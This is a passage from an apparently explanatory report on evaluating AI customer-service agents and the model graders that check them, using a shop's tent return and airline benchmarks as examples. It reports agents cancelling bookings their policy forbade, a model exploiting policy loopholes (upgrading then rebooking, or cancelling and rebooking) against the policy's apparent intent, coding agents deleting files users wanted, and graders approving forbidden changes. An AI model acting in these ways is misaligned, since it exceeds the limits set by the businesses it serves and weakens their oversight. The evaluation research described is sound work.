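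Language models disagreed as well. Four of them played the service agent in 400 scenarios, which paired each task with ten simulated customers. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. Some of this disagreement came from randomness within each model. When the same model handled a scenario three times, two runs matched 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b.

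These rates can't show how often real returns are ambiguous. The researchers chose 35 of the 40 tasks because a model had answered them differently across three trial runs, so much of the disagreement came from how the tasks were selected.

When a policy is unsettled, irrelevant factors can also influence decisions. Simulated customers with more extraverted or neurotic personalities did slightly better relative to the company's interests, although the correlations were only about 0.1. Agents with a "direct" persona refused more often than those with a "very helpful" one. A shop that hasn't decided what "unused" means may therefore treat two customers with identical tents differently because of how they write or how the agent's prompt is worded.

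#### What the human scores mean

In a separate exercise, three experts scored conversations between the agents and the simulated customers so that the researchers could calibrate a model grader. They used 11 five-point scales, including policy adherence, quality of reasoning and verbosity. Each expert scored 15 conversations and shared five of them with each colleague.

| Agreement between experts | Result |
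|---|---|
| Exactly the same score | 23% |
| Scores within one point | 72% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.09 |

Exact agreement ranged from 9% to 33% depending on the pair. After correction for chance, there was almost no agreement left.

Borkakoty and colleagues take the 72% agreement within one point as a sign that the experts agreed on the broad direction and differed only on the exact number. This seems too generous, because two people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, or 78% of the time if they used only 3, 4 and 5. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was also close to zero.

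The low agreement isn't good evidence of an ambiguous policy either. The researchers acknowledge that the small sample and subjective scales also contributed to it, and a verbosity scale has little to do with what "unused" means. The plausible outcomes that people ticked before seeing any conversation are much better evidence.

#### Taking the higher score

The researchers gave the model grader, GPT-5.4, five human-scored conversations as examples and tested it on the rest. It matched the reference score exactly 45% of the time and came within one point 84% of the time. On average it scored 0.33 points too high, though it was almost unbiased on the two scales for policy support. It was right only 56% of the time about which of the seven outcomes the agent had reached.

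How much this shows depends on where the reference scores came from. Of 29 conversations, 14 had only one annotator, whose scores became the reference. The other 15 had two annotators and an adjudicator, but about 75% of the annotators' disagreements had no explicit adjudicated decision. In those cases the researchers used the higher score. They call this choice conservative, but acknowledge that it favours the more generous reading.

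Suppose one expert gives a conversation 2 and the other gives it 4. The reference score becomes 4, and a model grader that also gives 4 looks perfectly accurate, even though its score is one point above the experts' midpoint.

The rule probably had a considerable effect on the whole reference set. If the experts disagreed on 77% of the scores they both gave, and three quarters of those disagreements were left unresolved, the rule decided about 58% of the doubly scored items, or 30% of all reference scores. The higher of two different scores is at least half a point above their midpoint, so the rule raised the average reference score by at least 0.15 points. Measured against the midpoints, the grader would have been about half a point too lenient instead of a third of a point. The same caution applies to its near-zero bias on policy support.

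A better rule would be to keep both scores and mark the item as unresolved. The team can then report the grader's accuracy on resolved items only and state how many are unresolved.

Borkakoty and colleagues also tested the effect of clarifying the policy. On 80 scenarios, explaining the unclear clauses raised the agents' policy-adherence scores by 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Instructions that dictated the resolution worked less well on average. The model grader assigned these scores, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result favours explaining a clause to the agent over giving it a fixed answer.

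### When the written policy and the expected result differ

Sometimes each clause of a policy is clear, but following all of them produces a result the policy's owner may not have intended. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench, an airline's policy banned changes to basic economy flights but let passengers in any class change cabin. When a basic economy customer needed a different flight, Claude Opus 4.5 planned to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight, which the policy allowed for the higher class. The benchmark's expected answer was a refusal, so it scored this as a failure.

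Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution insightful and legitimate, but the system card, a technical report on the same model, describes the behaviour as conflicting with the policy's apparent intent. The system card also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one because this didn't technically count as a modification.

The right view depends on what the airline wants. If it bans changes so that people who need flexibility will buy more expensive tickets, the upgrade serves that purpose, because the customer pays the difference. If it wants these passengers to keep their original flights whatever they pay, the upgrade defeats the purpose. A reviewer can't tell from the clauses which purpose the airline has. When Anthropic added wording to explain that the aim was to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped using the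 loopholes. Its score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% on a corrected version of the airline tasks, although the corrections also fixed other faults.

An expected result can also contradict the written policy, as Kirgis and colleagues found in nine of the τ-Bench airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned-up version, some answer keys required agents to cancel flights that the policy forbade them to cancel.

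A single verdict hides both problems, so reviewers should judge the agent's conduct separately from whether the company wants the result. Conduct covers whether the agent checked the facts, followed the policy as written and was honest with the customer. In the upgrade case, the agent's conduct passes, and the airline must decide whether it wants the result.

### Working through the tent return

The shop gives the tent episode to two reviewers. Neither sees the other's verdict, the automatic graders' verdicts or the agent's version. The Thai study's blinding was even stricter in its main exam, where the researchers mixed essays by eight language models with those of 42 human candidates and didn't tell the examiners that any models had taken part.

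Each reviewer records the relevant facts first, with message numbers, then quotes the clause, and only then gives a verdict. Here are their records:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Day 12; customer put the tent up once in the garden and packed it dry; $90 refunded | Same |
| Clause | Returns within 30 days if "unused" | Same |
| Conduct | Pass: the agent asked about the condition and looked up the policy | Pass |
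| Result | Fail: putting up a tent is using it | Unclear policy: "unused" could mean never put up (refuse) or never slept in (refund) |

Without an "unclear policy" option, reviewer B would have had to pick a side and would have looked more confident in the record than B was. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking raters for one answer with letting them select every answer they find reasonable. When a task is underspecified, a single answer captures less information than the full selection.

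Reviewers could also use the option to avoid deciding hard cases. Anyone who uses it should have to write down at least two readings of a particular clause and the result under each, as B did. A reviewer who can't do this is probably unsure about the facts and should go back to the transcript.

Reports need a separate category for unclear episodes. If reviewers pass 170 of 200 random episodes, fail 12 and mark 18 as unclear, the failure rate in the sample is between 6% and 15%, depending on how the policy's owner rules on the unclear episodes. Sampling error adds to that uncertainty.

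Having two people review every episode would double the review time. The shop could instead have a second reviewer label a random 40 of the 200 episodes, which would take about 13 extra hours at 20 minutes each, and send that reviewer every "unclear policy" verdict.

#### Adjudication

An adjudicator now compares the two records. Both cite the same facts and the same clause, so more discussion between A and B probably won't settle much. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators met to align their criteria and then relabelled independently, but their kappa on policy compliance was still only 0.306. The adjudicator instead sends both readings to the returns manager, who owns the policy, with a note on how many such returns the shop receives.

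The manager decides that customers may set an item up once at home to check it, so the final result is a pass. A and B's original verdicts stay on file, because a clause that reviewers keep disagreeing about probably needs rewriting.

If the manager had chosen the strict reading, the result would have failed because the shop didn't want the refund, but the conduct would still have passed because the agent broke no rule it had been given. As with the deadline rule, the shop should tell the agent about the strict reading before counting further refunds of this kind as failures of conduct. If the manager can't decide yet, the item stays unresolved and doesn't become a reference label.

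#### The casebook

The ruling goes into a casebook, a searchable list of decisions about unclear cases. An entry might be:

> In case 31 (4 December 2026), a customer put up a tent once in the garden and returned it clean and dry on day 12. The returns manager ruled that the "unused" clause in policy version 7 allows this return, because customers can't judge a tent's size from photographs. The ruling doesn't cover tents that someone has slept in, or items with a hygiene seal.

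The reason and the limits matter as much as the ruling, because the next case will be a little different. A reviewer can see that the reason also applies to a rucksack that a customer tried on at home, but that the entry doesn't apply to a swimsuit with a broken hygiene seal. For the swimsuit, the reviewer has to look for another entry or ask.

New reviewers can practise on old cases with the rulings hidden. When the policy changes, somebody needs to recheck the entries for the affected clauses, or reviewers will keep enforcing rules that no longer exist. If one clause has produced several rulings, the manager should rewrite it and give the new wording to the agent and its graders.

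### Testing a new wording

The manager might draft this: "Items must be unused. Trying an item once at home to check it does not count as use." Reviewers may disagree just as much when they apply this draft, even though it sounds clear. To find out, Dong and colleagues propose DELTA, which measures how much people disagree about what a wording permits in a set of concrete cases.

For each case, every rater answers two questions: does this wording permit it, and does this wording prohibit it? A rater who answers yes and then no gets a value of 1, and one who answers no and then yes gets 0. A rater who thinks that the wording does neither gets 0.5. If $\bar{x}$ is the average across raters, the disagreement on that case is

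$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

This is 0 when everyone firmly agrees and 1 when the raters split evenly. The score for the wording is the average of $d$ over all the cases. Suppose six reviewers apply the old clause and the new draft to four returns, and each gives a firm answer:

| Return | Old: reviewers who permit it | Old: $d$ | New: reviewers who permit it | New: $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
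| Tent, box opened but never unpacked | 5 of 6 | 0.56 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Tent put up once in the garden | 3 of 6 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Tent used for one night's camping | 1 of 6 | 0.56 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Headphones worn for a two-hour film | 2 of 6 | 0.89 | 3 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.75 | | 0.25 |

The draft is much clearer overall, but it makes the headphones case slightly less clear, because reviewers can't agree whether watching a whole film with them counts as trying them. The manager needs to add another sentence about headphones, and couldn't have learned this from the average alone.

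A case can score 1 for two different reasons. Three reviewers may be sure that the wording permits the return while three are sure that it prohibits it, or all six may think that it does neither. Dong and colleagues separate the two by splitting the score:

$$d = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of raters, $x_k$ is one rater's value, and $s^2$ is the variance between raters. The sum measures doubt within each rater, and $4s^2$ measures disagreement between raters. If the raters disagree with each other, the manager has to choose a reading. If every rater is in doubt, the wording probably doesn't address the situation, and the manager has to add a rule.

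Dong and colleagues tested the method on 20 invented university policies about speech and 20 cases based on real campus disputes, with 30 American adults judging each policy. They also built a cheaper version in which language models act as raters. Its ranking of the policies correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking, which is strong enough to help decide which clauses to examine first but too weak to replace people.

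Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. On a second set of policies, these ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse order of the DELTA scores. The researchers had designed that set to separate wordings that sound ambiguous from wordings that people disagree about in practice, so the result shows that direct ratings can fail badly, but not how often they do.

A shop could run the human version with little staff time. In the university study, people took a median of 18 minutes to judge two policies on 20 cases. At that pace, six reviewers could compare an old and a new clause in under two hours of combined working time.

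The scores are meaningful only for comparing wordings on the same cases with similar raters. Some test cases can come from the casebook, but a clause written to settle those cases will look clear when reviewers apply it to them. At least half the test cases should therefore be recent returns that the manager hadn't seen when drafting the clause.

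## Can automatic graders tell whether an agent followed a policy?

Automatic graders can check some policy rules very reliably. For example, a program can confirm that an agent verified a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Graders do much worse when they read a whole conversation and decide whether the agent followed a whole policy, and giving them the policy's text doesn't consistently help.

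Benchmark scores often leave out policy compliance. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, includes an airline task in which a model grader scores policy compliance, but that score has zero weight. The result depends only on whether the database ends in the right state and whether the agent told the customer the required facts.

### A forbidden cancellation that the grader approved

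In one τ²-bench episode, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark fails the episode because the booking should still exist, but a model grader that reads the transcript passes it.

Im measured how often this happens. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, worked on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks in 2,160 total episodes. Four automatic evaluators scored each episode. The benchmark score compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. The basic grader is GPT-4.1 mini, which reads the transcript without the policy or the answer key. The policy grader is the same model with the full policy in its prompt. The write check, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, uses code to compare whether the task called for a database change with whether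 the agent made one.

The basic grader judged every episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark score on only 56.2% of episodes. Running the grader twice would therefore not have revealed most of these disagreements. The grader passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it made the right decision about changing the database. Im chose the episodes partly for their patterns of disagreement, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes. The table shows each evaluator's agreement with the final human labels.

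| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Database decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Basic grader | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Policy grader | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On policy compliance, no grader beat a rule that labels every episode compliant. The differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that the graders were worse than the rule.

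Automatic graders have difficulty matching human labels of policy compliance partly because careful annotators often disagree on them. The two annotators at first agreed in 65% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met to align their criteria and decided to call an episode compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it along the way. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.306 because both annotators had become more likely to answer "compliant", which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595, so whether the meeting helped depends on which coefficient is used.

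The evidence on forbidden changes is clearer. The annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent changed the database when it should not have. Both the basic grader and the policy grader passed all 11. Long transcripts were cut to 12,000 characters in that test, but with the full text the basic grader still passed 10 and the policy grader passed all 11.

The write check caught all 11, but Im counted an episode among them only if the agent had made a change that the answer key didn't call for, which is exactly what the check looks for. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the database decision was wrong for any reason. The write check caught 24 of these, the benchmark score 40 and the basic grader 8. In most of the cases the write check missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

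A shop could use the write check for requests that should never change anything, such as a question about where a parcel is. Im suggests that companies specify whether each type of request should lead to a change. That won't work for returns, where the answer can depend on, for example, whether a tent counts as "unused".

### Why the policy didn't help

Im also gave the 120 labelled episodes, with full transcripts, to two stronger graders, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The annotators judged 55 of these episodes fully correct.

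| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

The two GPT-4.1 models were given the relevant clauses and still approved nearly every forbidden change, so missing information can't have been their main problem. Sol with the policy caught all 11 forbidden changes, but a grader that failed every episode would have done the same, and Sol failed 73% of the fully correct episodes.

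Suppose 400 of the shop's 10,000 monthly episodes contained a forbidden change, the other 9,600 were fully correct, and Sol made errors at the same rates. Without the policy, it would flag about 180 of the forbidden changes and 1,920 correct episodes. With the policy, it would flag all 400 forbidden changes and about 7,000 correct episodes. Reviewers would have to check about 23 more false alarms for each additional violation caught.

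Sol may have applied a stricter standard than the annotators, who had agreed to forgive mistakes that the agent later corrected. A grader that applies every clause literally could count each of those mistakes as a violation. Im didn't test this explanation. If it is right, some of the 40 rejections reflect different definitions of compliance, and a clearer instruction to the grader might prevent them.

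A grader can also have the policy but lack the facts needed to apply it. In some runs, Im had GPT-4.1 mini check each database change against the policy before it took effect. This verifier saw only the latest 20 messages, and sometimes only the latest eight, with each message cut to 800 characters. Almost 60% of retail tool results were longer than that. In one retail episode, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier couldn't confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. The checks didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, so a team should check that the grader receives the evidence it needs before blaming its judgment.

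Eleven episodes are too few for precise error rates. Sol approved 6 of the 11, which is compatible with a true approval rate of roughly 28% to 79%, even if the episodes are independent. Both agents date from April 2025. Newer agents probably make fewer blatant mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. All the graders came from OpenAI, and none was as recent as the GPT-6 models.

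The two annotators, one of whom was Im, worked for the same company. Shared assumptions could have shaped their labels, though their initial agreement of 65% on policy suggests that they judged independently. Im also repeated the main comparison without the adjudicated labels. This left ten forbidden changes, and both GPT-4.1 mini graders had passed all ten. It is therefore fairly certain that older, smaller graders approve forbidden changes, but Sol's exact error rates remain uncertain.

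The benchmark score also misses violations. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who studied the same airline tasks and found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy even though the final database was correct. An agent that refunds the right customer without checking who they are would pass any test that covers only the refund.

### Violations planted in service conversations

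Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the violations themselves. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave simulated service agents guidelines in which some rules had been replaced with incompatible ones. A rule to always offer two options couldn't replace a rule to offer at most three, because an agent that followed it would also follow the original. Graders then compared the conversations with the original guidelines. The benchmark has 318 conversations about airlines, healthcare and insurance, with an average of 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each.

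GPT-5 detected between 78% and 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, and GPT-4o between 51% and 57%. GPT-5 judged every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations. This understates the grader's ability, because it also had to name the guideline that applied to each turn. If errors were independent, a grader with about 92% accuracy on compliant turns and 80% on violations would judge only about 15% of conversations without a mistake.

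These rates probably understate how well graders would do on ordinary conversations, because Yang and colleagues kept a replacement rule only if another model grader had missed the resulting violation. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,400 airline examples, and it outperformed the leading general models even in other industries. This is promising for companies that want a cheap specialist grader, but the same process generated the training and test violations, so the model may partly have learned what that process tends to produce.

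### Rewording a policy without changing it

If a grader applies a policy, its verdicts should change when the rules change and stay the same when only the wording changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both expectations using a safety policy for AI agents and up to 500 transcripts per grader.

The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways without changing its meaning. They changed the sentence structure, used synonyms such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", or moved the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other features. About 97% of the rewrites passed at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the others until all of them passed.

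Some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't. The researchers therefore ran the original policy three times and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between those runs from the share that changed after a rewrite. As a further control, they switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change many verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe".

| Grader | Verdicts changed by a rerun | Extra changes, all three rewrites | Extra changes, moved exceptions | Changes, strict to lenient |
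|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

All but one of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy changed in the expected direction, so the graders responded to the rules. The lenient policy changed at least 32% of each grader's verdicts, while no meaning-preserving rewrite changed more than about 10% beyond the rate at which verdicts change on a rerun. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that graders react about as strongly to rewording as to real changes in policy.

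The smaller effect still matters because a shop's measured compliance rate could change when it moves the exceptions for sale items to the top of its returns policy, even though the agent and the rules are the same. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit dates to the policy also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, although a rerun would have changed some of these anyway.

A changed verdict can be an improvement. In one example, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, and the grader called its behaviour unsafe in all three runs with the original policy. When the exceptions were moved to the front, the grader called it safe. The new verdict was apparently right, but the reordering was not a good reason to change it.

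Sol, the only frontier model in the test, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than after a rerun. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with a meaning-preserving rewrite. This is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because about 30% of changes would fall into this category if they occurred at random. Three of the five rewrites in this analysis preserved the meaning (the other two shifted its emphasis or force), and half the cases in the main sample were clear. The result does show that Sol is inconsistent on clear cases as well as hard ones.

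Results for one policy may not hold for another. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller graders to rewording of the main policy but the most sensitive with a second policy. A shop would therefore have to run this test on its own returns policy. Neither policy in the study was as long as a large company's rulebook can be.

### Three graders and one rulebook

Graders that give stable verdicts may still disagree about what a policy means. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document on how the company's models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each to judge 5,000 responses by OpenAI models. Claude flagged 48.1% of them as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of graders agreed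 on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters after correcting for chance, was 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements between automatic graders and attribute most of them to different readings of the rules rather than to oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The o3 grader rated the response compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude rated it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. In another case, a model explained how banks assess loan applications. Claude accepted the answer as educational, but o3 faulted it as financial advice without a disclaimer.

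The study has no human reference labels, so it can't show which grader was right more often. The researchers wrote the prompts to force a choice between competing values, so agreement would probably be higher on routine refunds.

The result also depends on how the graders' verdicts are combined. On the prompts where OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of the graders found fault with all five models' answers 9.7% of the time. Counting an objection from any one grader raised the figure to 49.4%. A company that reports a compliance rate from several graders should therefore state how it combined their verdicts.

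### Narrow questions and whole transcripts

Graders can do much better on a narrow factual question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for 11 kinds of misconduct, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. Code-based checks handle seven of them, mostly by comparing the files before and after a run, and model graders handle the other four. Three people labelled 200 runs for those four, and the researchers compared the graders' verdicts with the majority label.

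| Question | Gemini 3 Flash: agreement (kappa) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read every file on a list, and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) |
| Did it do everything the task required? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) |
| Did it make unnecessary changes to the software environment? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) |

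Gemini was very accurate about which files the agent had read, because it only had to look for particular names in the log. To decide whether the agent had done everything the task required, it had to work out the combined effect of all the agent's actions across a long record. Im's graders had a similar job. But a grader can do poorly even on a narrow question. Claude agreed with people on 85% of the file-reading labels, which was barely better than chance.

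The high agreement on the last two questions is misleading. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas mainly to the rarity of violations, but Claude also missed every violation that people found. If violations are rare, its 98% agreement on 200 runs and kappa of −0.01 are possible only if Claude and the people flagged four runs in total and never the same one. There were too few violations to show that Claude can never catch them, but the 98% agreement is not evidence that it can.

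### Turning clauses into separate checks

Im proposes splitting a policy into clauses, checking each one against the recorded events, and keeping the clauses that need interpretation separate. For the shop's returns policy, the result might look like this:

| Clause | Check |
|---|---|
| Verify the customer's identity before any refund | Code: a successful identity check comes before the refund |
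| Refund only to the original payment method | Code: the refund and the order have the same payment details |
| Accept returns within 30 days | Code: compare the delivery date with the date of the request |
| Tell the customer how long the refund will take | Model grader: does any message after the refund give a time? |
| The item must be "unused" | A ruling from the casebook, or a person |

For the tent return, the first four checks could confirm most of the agent's conduct without a reviewer, who could then concentrate on the garden. It is also worth checking the agent's messages separately from its actions, as *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) does for τ-Bench, because an agent may refund the right amount and still misstate the policy to the customer.

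A grader that checks only the final record can miss steps done in the wrong order. If an agent issues a refund and verifies the customer afterwards, the final record shows both a refund and a verified customer. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) avoids this by replaying the episode and testing each of its ten rules against the state of the records at the moment of each tool call. A company can also run such checks before a change takes effect, which is useful when its own software doesn't enforce the rules. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the policy document in τ²-bench contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't enforce them.

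*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) combines code with small language models that each answer one narrow question, because code can't decide everything. A stronger model writes the questions and the code that combines the answers. Another model then invents cases in which the resulting program is likely to misapply the policy, and the program is revised until it handles them. On four tasks with 163 to 371 examples each, these programs had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested. They were about as accurate as leading reasoning models applied to the whole policy, cost much less to run, and gave far more stable verdicts.

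That is encouraging, but a strong model labels the invented cases based on its own reading of the policy. If that model misreads a clause, the finished program will repeat the mistake consistently. Mazza and Levi also work for Plurai, a company that sells this kind of software.

They describe two ways a program can depart from its policy. First, a question may no longer match its clause. For example, the program may check whether the customer ever set up the tent, although the returns manager has ruled that one trial at home is fine. Second, the program may be missing a clause or combine clauses wrongly. For example, it may apply the 30-day limit to sale items, which have only 14 days.

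*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests for both faults. It numbers the policy's requirements to check whether each has a rule. Then a language model that hasn't seen the original clause describes each rule in plain language, and the description is compared with the clause. The developers also compare the rules' decisions with those of a model grader, but they note that agreement shows only that the rules match the grader's interpretation. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains agents with rules compiled from written security policies, but three of the rules' conditions don't match the clauses they are supposed to enforce.

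Some policy clauses can't be translated into a single correct check. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven τ-Bench airline tasks whose policy permits more than one answer. The maintainers of a later version, τ³-bench, revised all seven by changing the customers' instructions or the expected actions, without changing the policy. Two of the tasks depend on the same clause, but the agent is now supposed to allow a workaround in one and refuse in the other, so no check based on that clause alone can match both answers.

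Separate checks are therefore a good choice for clear rules about recorded facts, but the evidence that they can replace people on the other clauses is much weaker. Im has published the transcripts and human labels, so developers could test their own checks on the same 120 episodes.

### When a grader picks one reading

A model grader will usually return a verdict on the tent even if the returns manager has never decided what "unused" means. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to this in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They define ambiguity collapse as a language model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would otherwise have debated it. If the grader marks the tent refund as a violation, it has in effect set part of the shop's returns policy. The verdict looks like a routine application of the rules, so nobody knows there was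 a choice to make.

Adding definitions resolves some unclear cases but not all of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish a term with several meanings from one whose meaning is clear but whose boundary is not. The manager can settle whether "unused" means never put up or never slept in. Even then, some customer will put up the tent three times in one weekend, and the grader will have to decide whether that still counts as trying it.

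On this view, agreement among graders may even hide the problem, because a shared interpretation of the policy looks like a fact. Im's and Weng's measures of consistency can't detect this kind of error, because a grader could give the same verdict on every run and with every rewording while applying an interpretation that the company would reject.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often collapse leads to bad decisions. It also accepts that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful. A shop can't leave every return open to debate, and once the manager has chosen a reading, the grader should apply it every time. The objection is strongest for clauses that nobody with authority has interpreted.

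Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a possible remedy from content moderation. A model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy, and a person reviews any case with inconsistent verdicts. Weng's results suggest this filter would be unreliable. Depending on the grader, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases with meaning-preserving rewrites, so people would review many cases unnecessarily. A grader that isn't sensitive to wording could also give an ambiguous case the same verdict under every paraphrase, so no person would review it.

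Giving the grader the rival readings would probably work better. The shop could run it once with "unused" defined as never put up and once with it defined as never slept in. If the verdict changes, the returns manager needs to decide which definition applies. Graders seem well suited to this, since nearly all the changes in Weng's strict-to-lenient test went in the expected direction. But the method only finds ambiguities that somebody has already noticed, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the cases in which the verdict stayed the same.

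## Can automatic graders judge tone?

A model grader can usually tell whether an agent apologised. It is harder to judge whether the apology suited this customer at this point in the conversation, and people often disagree about that too. The apology is visible in the text, but its fit also depends on what happened earlier, what the agent did about the problem and how the company wants to sound.

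### Two apologies for one kettle

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle is writing for the third time, and the shop's agent could send either of two replies. Both report the $84 refund and offer a new kettle by Friday, so they differ mainly in tone.

The gushing reply reads, "I completely understand how upsetting this must be, and I'm so sorry for any inconvenience! Birthdays are such special moments. I've refunded $84, and a new kettle could reach you on Friday. Your happiness means everything to us!"

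The plain reply reads, "I'm sorry you've had to write three times about this. I've refunded $84, and a new kettle could reach you on Friday, the day before the party. Shall I order it?"

| Question | Gushing reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent apologise? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it acknowledge the customer's feelings? | Yes | No |
| Does it say something warm about the occasion? | Yes | No |
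| Does it end on a friendly note? | Yes | No |
| Does the apology name what went wrong for this customer? | No | Yes |

On a checklist of the first four questions, the gushing reply scores four out of four and the plain reply scores one. Many customers would probably find the gushing reply less sincere, because its apology would fit almost any complaint. It would sound worse if the agent had used the same sentence in its two earlier replies, which a grader that sees only the latest message can't detect. Some customers may like the exclamation marks, and the same warmth might be charming in a reply to someone's first order.

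### How well do graders recognise empathy?

The best evidence in favour of graders comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). The study used 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and a person offered support. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions, such as how much unsolicited advice the supporter gave or how understood the reply would make the other person feel. Three communication experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and several language models answered the same 21 questions.

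Pairs of experts had a median weighted kappa of 0.58. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median of 0.60 with the experts, while crowdworkers had only 0.33. The model also tended to agree with the experts on questions where the experts agreed with one another.

The model's tiny lead doesn't show that it is better than an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than the single ratings they used to compare experts. The model's prompt also included three conversations with expert scores. But crowdworkers did much worse than the model, so untrained reviewers may not judge empathy better than a model does. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For example, the experts considered one supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", dismissive, while individual crowdworkers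 thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

Experts agreed most about behaviour that leaves clear evidence in the text, such as a suggestion or a question. Their median kappa was 0.77 for practical advice and 0.69 for encouraging the other person to elaborate. It was 0.29 for whether a reply communicated understanding of the person's experiences and feelings. Kumar and colleagues explain that raters answering such questions have to guess at the speaker's intentions and the listener's emotional state, which a transcript doesn't show.

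The model did best on encouraging elaboration, at 0.86, and worst on dismissing emotions, at 0.17. Experts found dismissal hard to judge too, but less so, with pairs of them reaching 0.35 to 0.51. This weakness is a problem for a shop because a reply that brushes off a complaint probably does more damage than one that leaves out a question.

Experts may also be the wrong standard. In one collection, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. Crowdworkers agreed with these ratings more than experts did on six of the nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. This may be only because crowdworkers and the people who described their problems both rate generously. Even so, a grader could match a shop's trained reviewers almost perfectly and still predict poorly how customers feel.

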